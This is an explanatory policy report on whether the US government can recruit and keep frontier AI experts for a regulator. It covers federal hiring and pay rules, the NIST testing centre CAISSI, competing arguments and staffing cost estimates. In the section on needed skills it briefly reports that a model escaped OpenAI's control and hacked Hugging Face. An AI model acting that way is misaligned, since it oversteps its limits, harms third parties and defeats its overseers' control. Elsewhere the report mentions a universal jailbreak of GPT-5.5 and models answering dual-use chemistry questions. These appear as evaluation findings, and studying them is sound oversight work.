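# Can the US government hire and keep frontier AI experts?

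## How the US government hires and pays technical staff, and who works on frontier AI

Critics of a US federal regulator for artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the people able to judge the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them. They say the government cannot hire enough of these experts or keep the ones it hires.

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop them. No federal agency licenses these models, but a small centre in the Commerce Department tests some of them with the companies' consent, and several national security agencies have technical staff. How well the government could staff a regulator depends partly on which experts it would need and partly on agencies' hiring and pay rules.

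### Three groups of AI staff

"AI talent" covers people with quite different jobs. Frontier researchers and evaluators can build, test or secure the most capable models. *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) job notice that closed in February 2026, describes one such job in government: evaluating cutting-edge systems, tracking AI developments and security risks around the world, and producing tools and reports for officials.

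Engineers who deploy AI adapt existing models to an agency's data, software and legal duties. NIST has these engineers too. In a slide presentation on its AI work, NIST (2026) described an internal programme that provides its staff with meeting transcription, support chatbots and coding assistants. Someone can be very good at this work without being able to tell whether a new model would help a novice make a chemical weapon.

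The government also employs policy staff with some technical knowledge, who write guidance, run programmes and brief decision-makers. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises a closed discussion that a Georgetown University research centre hosted in August 2024. The participants agreed early on that the government needs programme managers, strategists and policy analysts who understand AI, as well as technical specialists.

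The objection to a regulator is mainly about frontier researchers and evaluators. If an agency counts all its "AI hires" together, the total can be high even when nobody there can test a frontier model. Agencies also lack a common vocabulary for these roles, and some participants at the Georgetown discussion wanted a shared list of AI jobs and skills like the one NIST maintains for cybersecurity. Others complained that agencies recruit people to build advanced tools and then steer them into general IT work. One participant guessed that 20 per cent of the government's AI talent goes unidentified. The estimate is anonymous and has no method behind it, but it suggests that official counts could be too low as well as too high.

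### From job notice to first day

Most federal civilian employees belong to the competitive service, which means they were hired through a competition open to all applicants. It had about 1.2 million employees in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Congress created the system in 1883 to end hiring by party loyalty and personal connection, and much of the procedure that frustrates applicants today stems from that aim. Agencies do their own hiring, but the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets qualification standards, writes the government-wide rules and runs USAJOBS, the website where agencies must advertise.

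From 4 to 29 December 2025, the Commerce Department's testing centre advertised for an "AI Research Scientist (IT Specialist)" in Washington or San Francisco (NIST, 2025). Applicants had to be US citizens, apply through USAJOBS and keep their résumés to two pages. The centre also had an online form for people generally interested in working there, but filling it in did not count as applying. The double job title reflects OPM's classification standards, which agencies use to give each job an occupational series, an official title and a grade.

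Under the standard competitive procedure, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, an agency must complete several steps before the researcher sees a job notice. Since October 2025, a hiring committee at each agency has had to approve filling every vacancy. Staff then list the job's tasks and the skills they require, or confirm that an old job analysis still fits. The notice must contain 18 items of information. For most professional jobs it also includes four essay questions, which OPM and the White House introduced in May 2025. One asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

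After the job posting closes, the agency's human resources office checks whether each applicant is legally eligible and then whether they are qualified. Until 2025, many offices relied on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills, often from one to five. This was a poor way to find people to evaluate frontier AI because it rewarded confidence as much as skill. Agencies now need express permission from the Office of Personnel Management to rank applicants by self-ratings, and they must use at least one technical or alternative assessment.

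Under the "rule of many", which now governs ranking, the agency sends the hiring manager the names of all eligible applicants who meet a set score, or a fixed number or percentage of the highest-ranked. The manager interviews some of them and makes an offer. Veterans' preference, a legal advantage for eligible former members of the armed forces, can narrow the manager's choice.

A researcher who accepts an offer has to wait before starting. NIST requires a drug test for some jobs, and many federal jobs require a background investigation. New employees usually start with a probationary or trial period, during which the agency can dismiss them more easily than long-serving employees.

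An agency with direct-hire authority can skip much of this. OPM's *Hiring Authorities* explains that OPM can grant that authority where there is a critical hiring need or a severe shortage of candidates. The agency still gives public notice of the job, but it may then appoint a qualified applicant without the usual rating, ranking and veterans' preference. In early 2026 NIST used direct hire to recruit a computer scientist to write technical guidelines for AI, citing a "severe shortage of candidates". That phrase is only weak evidence for the critics, because it is the wording of the legal test and an agency that wants to hire quickly has good reason to use it.

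Agencies can also hire through the excepted service, which covers jobs that the law, the president or OPM has exempted from competitive examining, including those of government lawyers. Agencies use their own hiring procedures for these jobs but must still choose on merit, according to Graduate School USA's *Excepted Service & Appointments Outside the Competitive Service*. The drawback is that an excepted employee who later wants a competitive-service job generally has to apply alongside the public.

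Apart from how people are hired, government jobs differ in how long they last. A term appointment has a fixed end date, often two years away. NIST has advertised term posts that it may extend up to four years without a new competition. A fixed term may suit a researcher who wants to do public service between company jobs, but it may not suit one who has a mortgage and a permanent offer elsewhere.

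The General Schedule (GS) sets pay for about 1.5 million white-collar employees. OPM's *General Schedule* describes a grid of 15 grades, from GS-1 to GS-15, with ten steps in each. A bachelor's degree typically qualifies someone for GS-5 and a master's for GS-9. The hiring agency sets each job's grade by its difficulty and responsibility. New employees usually start at step 1, although the agency can start someone with superior qualifications at a higher step. Each step is worth roughly 3 per cent of salary, and moving from step 1 to step 10 within a grade normally takes 18 years. Most employees also receive locality pay, a percentage supplement based on local wages, and OPM can approve special rates for hard-to-fill occupations.

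The grid is predictable and fairly easy to defend against charges of favouritism, but salaries under it depend only weakly on what another employer would pay a particular person. Agencies sometimes try to get round this by hiring technical staff at GS-13, GS-14 or even GS-15. Participants told Hague and colleagues that this narrows the salary gap but can leave the recruit with little room for promotion.

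The researcher in the example would not have had a GS grade, because NIST runs its own system, which sorts jobs by career path and pay band and ties raises and bonuses to performance ratings. The pay chart in NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) matches five bands to the 15 GS grades, so managers have a wider range in which to set a salary. The December 2025 notice offered between $120,579 and $195,200. NIST, the one civilian agency that already tests frontier models, therefore has more freedom over pay than most agencies, and its experience tests the objection under better than average conditions.

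### CAISSI, the federal testing centre

The Biden administration set up that centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

An "SI engineer" in a federal job notice is an AI engineer. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. But according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*,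 the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Agencies have mostly complied, though both terms still appear, sometimes on the same page.

On paper CAISSI is a research unit that reports directly to the director of NIST. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six small teams:

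- Frontier Assessment measures the general capabilities of American and foreign models, and works with companies on tests before release.
- Cyber tests how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities.
- Chem/Bio does similar work on chemical and biological capabilities, including the design of biological molecules.
- Agent Security attacks AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, to see whether outsiders can hijack them.
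- Applied Systems studies how AI performs in real use, for instance how much it raises productivity.
- Partnerships handles agreements with companies and universities, and helps to develop guidelines and voluntary standards.

Most of these jobs belong to the frontier group, though Partnerships also needs people who can negotiate and draft. None of the teams was hiring when NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026.

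CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with companies. NIST reported that by March 2026 the centre had memoranda of understanding with three frontier companies. These gave it privileged access to models before and after release. They also waived the companies' terms of service, which would otherwise bar staff from trying to break through a model's safeguards. CAISI and the companies share results confidentially and use them to improve safeguards and test methods.

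CAISSI brings in outside expertise and data through cooperative research agreements with other organisations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that came out of an agreement with the company Scale AI. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful ends. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale, which specialises in building such tests, ran about 30 frontier models through the test. Even when models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it. The agreement with Scale lets CAISSI obtain specialist work without employing every specialist, but it also makes the centre rely on a company that sells testing services to both government and industry.

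CAISSI is not a regulator, so it can test a model only if its developer agrees, and it cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to reach voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security and help industry write voluntary standards. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares the centre with the federal agency for road safety, which crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet.

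Trump's main order on frontier models, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes the same voluntary approach. Under the order, signed in June, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, decides which models count as "covered" using a classified test of cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in setting up the scheme.

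CAISSI's place within NIST has become uncertain. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A month later, according to ABC News, two former officials said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The centre had no permanent director at the time and a budget of about $10 million a year.

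### Other federal employers

Other parts of the government also have people who understand frontier AI systems. CAISI chairs a taskforce on AI and national security whose other members, as of March 2026, were the NSA, the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce is meant to give CAISI access to knowledge that a small centre could never hold by itself. For example, judging whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon takes a biologist as well as a machine-learning engineer.

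The Energy Department's national laboratories have scientists, supercomputers and large stores of research data. In November 2025 Trump made them the base of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). That work is mostly about using AI for science, and not everyone who does it well would be good at evaluating commercial models. The NSA's work is more relevant, since its role in the June order requires staff who can measure what a frontier model can do in a cyberattack. But its testing is classified, and a civilian regulator that had to give public reasons for its decisions could not simply adopt the results.

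## Four views on whether the government could staff an AI regulator

A few federal offices already test frontier models, but many critics doubt that the government could find enough experts to run a regulator. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a television interviewer, "There's no one in the government that can get it right." The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) quoted the remark and replied that such statements "border on the hyperbolic".

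People disagree with Schmidt for different reasons. Some say the government could recruit enough experts if it paid more and hired faster. Others say the government created much of the shortage itself. A third group says experts can work for the government, or for a body it oversees, without becoming permanent employees.

### The argument against a regulator

Set out in full, the critics' argument has four premises:

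- To regulate frontier AI well, an agency needs expertise close to that of the companies.
- Few people have this expertise, and most of them work for the companies.
- The government cannot hire enough of these people or keep the ones it hires.
- Without them, a regulator would be ineffective, do harm or end up serving the companies it oversees.

If all four are true, Congress has a strong reason not to create an AI regulator. Critics differ in which premises they defend.

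The argument that a regulator needs nearly as much expertise as the companies it oversees rests largely on how fast the technology changes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that traditional regulation is unlikely to adapt quickly enough, and that a central government regulator is a poor choice for practical and political reasons. He notes that companies update their models almost every week. Many of lawmakers' thresholds for identifying frontier models would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from training after the main training run. Officials who have never worked on such systems would struggle to foresee the next such change. According to a summary by SmarterX, a company that publishes AI news and training, Ball observed in a 2026 essay that almost nobody setting AI policy in government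 had worked at a frontier company. According to the same summary, a safety standard written today could be out of date in two or three months.

Few people dispute that frontier AI experts are scarce. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, says the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, says in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) that less than 1 per cent of people with AI doctorates go into government. This is only a rough measure of the government's share of experts, since many capable engineers at AI companies do not have a doctorate.

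Critics think high salaries will keep the experts at AI companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee (transcript on openparliament.ca) that investors give these companies vast sums because they expect them to build machines that can do everyone's job. The companies spend some of that money on salaries that governments cannot match, he said, and he thought the imbalance would take a long time to correct. If he is right, the pay gap could widen as AI improves, because better models would attract more investment.

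An agency without enough expertise might approve a dangerous model because its staff cannot find what is wrong with it, or hold back a safe one because they misread a test. Its staff might also depend so heavily on the companies' explanations that they come to see the risks as the companies do, which is a form of regulatory capture. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects capture, political interference and legal uncertainty from any federal body with the power to decide which models are safe to release. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups would find it much harder.

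Some opponents would object to an AI agency even if it had excellent staff. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The president could fire the head of an AI regulator at will, so a technically sound finding might have no effect if the president disliked it. Higher salaries would not solve this problem, which also affects recruitment because researchers who expect politicians to overrule the evidence have less reason to take the job.

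### Better pay and faster hiring

In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) agrees that the government is badly short of AI experts but thinks it could hire many more. He wrote the paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He says federal jobs cannot compete because of pay caps, slow hiring and rules that can make recruits sell their shares in technology companies. Congress and OPM could change these rules. The Pentagon can already hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" without following the usual procedures and pay them more than people in comparable jobs, and Mahmood suggests that Congress give other agencies a similar power for AI experts.

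This reply does not require the government to match what the companies offer. Mahmood writes that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission, its ideology or its "startup" environment. If so, an agency that paid well by public standards and offered important work might recruit a small share of them, which might be enough. Britain has shown that a government can recruit at least some such people. Gadinis reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on almost any topic.

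But Mahmood wants experts who can help agencies buy and use AI, assess models for national security and see where the technology is heading, partly so that the government can remove unnecessary rules sooner. He does not set out to defend a regulator. Many of the jobs he wants filled call for engineers who can adapt existing models, and filling them would not prove that the government could recruit people to test new ones. He also warns that faster hiring alone will not be enough. Agencies already use direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs, and he thinks it has made choosing between candidates easier without solving the harder problem of attracting them.

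Several of his proposals would bring people in part-time or for a year or two, so they answer the claim that the government cannot hire experts better than the claim that it cannot keep them. A regulator could function with high turnover if it replaced people as fast as they left, but it would lose them just as they learned how the companies behave and what the agency had decided in earlier cases.

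### A shortage of the government's own making

The labour market seems a weaker explanation for the shortage if the government has been turning experts away or declining to pay for them. Congress had neglected in-house expertise well before the second Trump administration. Foreign Policy for America's *The Government Can 'Get It Right' on AI* (2023) put the combined staff of existing federal technology offices at only around 400. Some had no regular funding from Congress and relied on occasional grants or charged other agencies for help, which made it harder for those agencies to use them.

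Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, extended the argument to dismissals. He wrote in February 2025 about a reported plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, including staff at its centre for testing frontier models. He warned that the plan would shrink an already small pool of experts and put off future applicants, who would no longer see government work as secure. Job security is one of the few advantages an agency has over a start-up, so losing it could hurt recruitment. To show the scale of the loss, Frazier compared the roughly 500 people with the 205 who received AI doctorates in 2022. The comparison overstates the loss, because the 497 were not all AI experts and probably included staff from the government's semiconductor programme.

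Frazier also argued that losing NIST staff would delay the administration's own plans, because NIST mostly does the technical work of carrying out policies that others set. He was answering a defence that supporters of the cuts might offer, that removing staff who were cautious about AI would speed up progress.

He did not blame politics for the whole shortage. According to the same article, private companies had long attracted experts with much higher wages. In July 2026 he made a broader criticism, telling Axios that the government had failed to recruit and keep technical experts from the start, and he called CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency "sidelined" and underfunded. Axios put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, while ABC News reported roughly $10 million that autumn. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre needed $84 million a year to do the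 work assigned to it in Trump's AI plan, so either budget would limit hiring regardless of the pay rules.

Others have made the same complaint since. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an October commentary, calls for the government to rebuild its expertise now. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says recent cuts have wiped out decades of in-house knowledge of cybersecurity threats. According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), the administration chose someone with frontier experience, Colin Burns, to lead CAISI, but replaced him because he had once worked for Anthropic.

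Critics of a regulator can accept that politicians caused the shortage and still keep their conclusion. If presidents and Congress repeatedly cut or politicise expert offices, they may well do the same to an AI regulator. Answering these critics therefore also requires some way to restrain future politicians. Mahmood proposes that Congress write CAISI's mission into law to guard it against political turnover. He worries that a future administration would impose diversity programmes on the centre, whereas Frazier was worried about Trump's layoffs. The same law might help with both, although it could not stop a later Congress from cutting the budget.

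### Experts who are not permanent employees

The third premise depends on the assumption that the government must employ experts to use what they know. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law & AI, questions that assumption. It agrees with the critics that most relevant expertise is outside government, but it includes universities, federally funded research centres, non-profits and independent researchers as well as companies. The paper proposes a reserve of experts who already hold security clearances and whom agencies could call up in a crisis. The pay gap would then matter less, since someone who spends two months in government gives up much less than someone who changes career.

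The institute designed this plan for emergencies, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A regulator that reviewed every major model would need some of its experts all year, and they would have to be independent of the company whose model it was reviewing. The plan therefore shows that the government could add to its expertise quickly, but not that borrowed experts could do most of a regulator's work.

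Some proposals go further and move testing out of government. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies the body would test. He wants industry to provide most of the money so that the body can attract "world-class technical talent" and afford enough computing power. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and could later be required to pass the tests to sell in the United States.

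Ball, who opposes a central regulator, proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from some lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Gadinis prefers written standards and independent auditors, as in accounting, where a board sets the rules and its members have given up their ties to firms. Using experts outside government therefore appeals to opponents of an AI agency as well as to people who want one. Kahn reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation, said Hassabis's plan was better than having the government try to regulate frontier AI directly.

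Industry funding creates a conflict of interest. Kahn describes complaints that FINRA favours the brokerage firms that fund it. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, examined the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA had labelled none, while SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG's clients may benefit from this criticism, but its count is based on public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

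Private bodies also need a public authority behind them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and because the SEC oversees it. They want a new expert agency for AI. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his plan, argues in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance of earlier technologies coordinated technical work well but quickly reached its limits when used alone. Any of these plans would therefore need some officials who could judge whether the private testers were doing a good job. That probably takes fewer people than running all the tests, but they would need many of the same skills.

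### Combining the replies

An agency could use all three replies at once. It could pay a permanent core of evaluators more than the General Schedule allows, have its mission protected in law and bring in outside specialists when a model raised an unfamiliar risk. Mahmood's paper already combines higher pay with a part-time reserve of technologists. The surge plan also calls for new hiring authorities and better recruiters inside government.

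The replies also depend on one another. A higher salary will attract few people if they expect to lose their jobs after the next election. Borrowed experts need permanent colleagues who can decide what to test and who will notice if a visitor is being lenient with a former employer. Stable funding does not help much if the agency is not allowed to spend it on competitive salaries.

An industry-funded body might, however, make it harder for the government to hire and keep its own experts. It would recruit from the same small group as the federal testing centre and could pay more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, people who can test frontier models are scarce outside government as well as inside it, so a well-funded private tester might fill its jobs by hiring the federal centre's staff. Even with a large budget, the body would depend on the companies at first, because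 Hassabis expects it to develop its first tests in consultation with them and to build the capacity for independent tests only later.

### Which kinds of oversight the argument rules out

How much expertise a regulator needs depends on what Congress asks it to do. California and New York require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials, as Ramzanali and Lenhart describe. An official can check that a company has published its framework without knowing how to build a model. Judging whether the framework is any good takes more skill, but even a weak regulator can make information public for outside researchers to judge. The critics' argument is therefore not a strong objection to such rules.

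This argument has more force when the government must test models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but would not let it block the release. If the centre missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to do the tests. With too few staff, tests would go unfinished and the public would lose a safeguard, but the companies would face little delay.

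The argument is most serious for an agency that can stop a release. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants such an agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block models from its first day. A mistake by inexperienced staff could then keep a useful product off the market. If companies also had to wait for approval, a shortage of testers would delay the whole industry. Congress can choose whom a staffing shortage hurts by setting what happens when a deadline passes, but any rule would hurt someone.

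The number of companies matters even for a powerful agency. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier developers and suggested that, at this scale, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. Ball similarly concedes that the law can deal with frontier developers without "a massive near-term boost in state capacity" because there are so few of them. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, he also says that the federal government should have a robust capacity to evaluate whether frontier models could help malicious people cause catastrophic harm. His case against a central regulator, one of the most developed, therefore does not depend on the claim that the government can never employ good testers.

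Krueger accepts the shortage but disputes critics' assumption that the government needs expertise before it can regulate. Asked how a government could reach the companies' level of competence, he told the Canadian committee that the first step was probably to hold the companies more accountable and regulate them more seriously. A government with legal powers can demand documents, tests and explanations that it could not produce itself, and its staff can learn from them. It may make bad decisions while it learns, which is another reason to start with disclosure before giving an agency the power to block releases.

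The argument also has to apply to alternatives such as relying on existing agencies. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* opposes licensing partly because existing agencies can already enforce existing laws against AI companies. Those agencies may not need frontier experts to handle ordinary fraud or discrimination. But to judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, an existing agency needs the same experts as a new one and mostly has to recruit them under the same federal rules. The Brennan Center makes this complaint about Trump's June order on frontier models, saying that it relies on the Treasury Department for leadership although the Treasury lacks the necessary expertise.

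Courts are a partial exception. Judges do not need to employ AI researchers, because each side in a lawsuit can bring its own expert witnesses and demand documents from the other. But the injured party still has to find an expert who does not work for the industry. Courts also usually act after the harm has happened, which may be good enough for a faulty product but is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

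The government has intervened in these decisions even without a regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and the company had to withdraw them. The department lifted the restrictions within weeks, after private negotiations. Londoño writes that the government relied on verbal evidence and that no expert-led evaluation was reported. One source told Axios that the episode might not have happened if the government and industry had agreed on how to assess the severity of a jailbreak. Londoño dislikes pre-approval of models, but he thinks this improvised approach may be worse than a formal process, which would at least have to give technical reasons. The episode is awkward for critics who rely on the shortage of experts, because officials made a technical decision about frontier models anyway, with less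 visible expertise behind it.

The argument therefore counts against particular powers, whichever body holds them, more than against having a regulator at all. How strongly it counts depends on several questions of fact:

- How many experts would a regulator need? A few dozen would be a small share of the field, whereas a need for thousands would strongly favour the critics.
- How large a pay cut will good evaluators accept? Mahmood's case requires enough of them to take a public salary that is still well below the companies' offers.
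- How many willing candidates does the government lose to slow hiring, security clearances and rules on owning shares?
- Have recruitment drives brought in people who can test frontier models, or mainly engineers who help agencies use AI?
- Did the experts who left government go for better pay, or because of layoffs and political interference? Frazier's argument is stronger if politics drove them out.
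- Can experts on loan do enough of the work without favouring the companies they came from or hope to join?

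## How many experts a federal AI agency would need

An agency that tested every major frontier model would probably need 100 to 150 technical specialists. The most detailed public cost estimate implies a number at the top of that range, and Britain does similar work with more than 100 technical staff. A regulator that could block releases would need more people, though many of the extra staff would be lawyers and inspectors. CAISI's present budget would pay for perhaps two dozen people.

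### Which tasks need frontier researchers

A regulator needs people who can find out what a finished model can do and whether its developer has made it safe. This work draws on much of the same knowledge that a company's staff need to invent and train a new model, but a regulator needs less of it, and some of its tasks require very little.

Designing new tests is the most demanding task. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), nobody yet knows how to test reliably for a model's resistance to deliberate attack or for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. These problems require research by people who know from experience how models are trained and how they fail. IFP expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to help develop the tests for weapons risks.

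A model's test score depends heavily on its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps, so testers have to try many set-ups to find out what the model can do at its best. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty. Good software engineers can do most of this if a few experienced researchers guide them. IFP assigns few staff to tests of general ability, because the industry already does those well.

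Judging a company's own safety evidence takes fewer people, but they have to be very good. A reviewer must notice when the company has left out a relevant test or relied on an assumption that held for last year's models but doesn't hold for the current one. The critics' premise is most convincing here, because hiring more average reviewers doesn't make up for lacking one who knows what to ask.

Writing standards mostly requires people who understand measurement, law and negotiation, plus a few technical experts to tell them what is feasible. Investigating incidents requires a different mix of skills. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Cybersecurity investigators could reconstruct much of such an attack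 from logs, but the agency would also need someone who understood how the developer had trained and confined the model to judge whether the developer should have foreseen the attack.

The paper on surge capacity from the Institute for Law & AI and its partner sorts AI security experts into eight groups, including foundational research, model evaluation, hardware engineering, data forensics, application security, and risk governance. An agency that looked for all these skills in the same few hundred frontier researchers would make recruitment much harder than it has to be.

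### A budget built up from tasks

IFP published its estimate in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a sharp rise in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. It grouped the work that the Trump administration had given CAISI, mainly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, into four workstreams. To estimate the staff each would need, IFP consulted people at leading AI evaluation organisations and looked at staffing in similar bodies, including Britain's.

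IFP estimated that each person would cost about $350,000 a year. It started with a salary of $195,200, the top step of GS-15 in Washington in 2025 and the most that CAISI offered in its December 2025 job notice. It then multiplied this by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's budget, to cover the other costs of employing someone.

| Workstream | Annual cost | Implied staff (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
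| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI developments and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

The staff numbers in the table are each cost divided by $351,360, which is the salary times 1.8. All four results are within a few hundredths of a whole number, so IFP very likely built its costs from these headcounts or ones very close to them.

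The $52 million leaves out managers, support staff and equipment. IFP allows roughly one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and adds 10 per cent for other overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. These additions bring the cost of each employee to about $456,000 a year and the total for what IFP calls an "equipped" centre to as much as $84 million. That would pay for about 184 staff in total. Applying the support ratio directly gives a slightly smaller number, between 163 and 173.

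IFP also costed a "limited" centre at $26 million, enough for about 57 people if the overheads are in proportion. The centre would run the core tests on new American and foreign models, covering weapons, cyberattacks, backdoors and Chinese propaganda, and write baseline standards. It would meet industry representatives twice a year and keep a small team for international standards bodies. It could do little to guide intelligence collection on foreign AI projects, or to help set up a planned centre where banks, utilities and other operators would report AI-enabled attacks.

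Some of IFP's assumptions probably make its figures too low. It applies one salary to everybody, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. It also assumes that most tests can run for many years before they need major changes, so the engineers who built them can move to other work. This seems optimistic, because models improve so quickly that a test can become too easy within months. IFP also kept its research teams small, reasoning that people outside government can do much of the work on backdoors and attacks.

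On the other hand, IFP wants Congress to give the centre more money, so it has little reason to look for savings. Its list of tasks includes some that a regulator could do without, such as hackathons and joint projects with the Pentagon's research agency.

The surge paper says that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive" and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. IFP's figures support the second claim better than the first. Tripling what the government pays for each of the 119 people in the first three workstreams would add about $84 million a year before overheads, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter by IFP's comparison. Congress could afford that, but an agency cannot pay such salaries without legal authority.

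### What Congress has provided

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. Congress allowed "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. A letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), cited both figures in its request for full funding of NIST's AI work.

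The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. IFP counts half of the loan in each year to get an annual budget of $15 million, which is why some reports give the centre's budget as $10 million and others as $15 million. The loan covered only those two years, and fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026.

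CAISI does not publish a headcount. If each employee costs $456,000 in total, as IFP assumes, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. The actual number could be quite different, because other parts of NIST may lend staff and the centre may spend more or less on contractors and computing than IFP assumed.

For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million, an increase of about $16 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, says the increase would support 34 new AI jobs in the part of NIST's budget that includes the centre. That comes to about $470,000 per job, which is close to IFP's figure. This suggests IFP's costs are realistic by the government's standards. IFP notes that the request is about what a limited centre would need, and that officials prepared it before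 the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5.

The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, mostly by dropping one-off projects and ending a programme that helps small manufacturers. One of IFP's fallback plans is for NIST to move money to the centre from its main research account. IFP put that account at about $1.1 billion and considered roughly 70 per cent of it flexible. The request would leave the account with $729 million, so any transfer would take a larger share of the money available to other laboratories.

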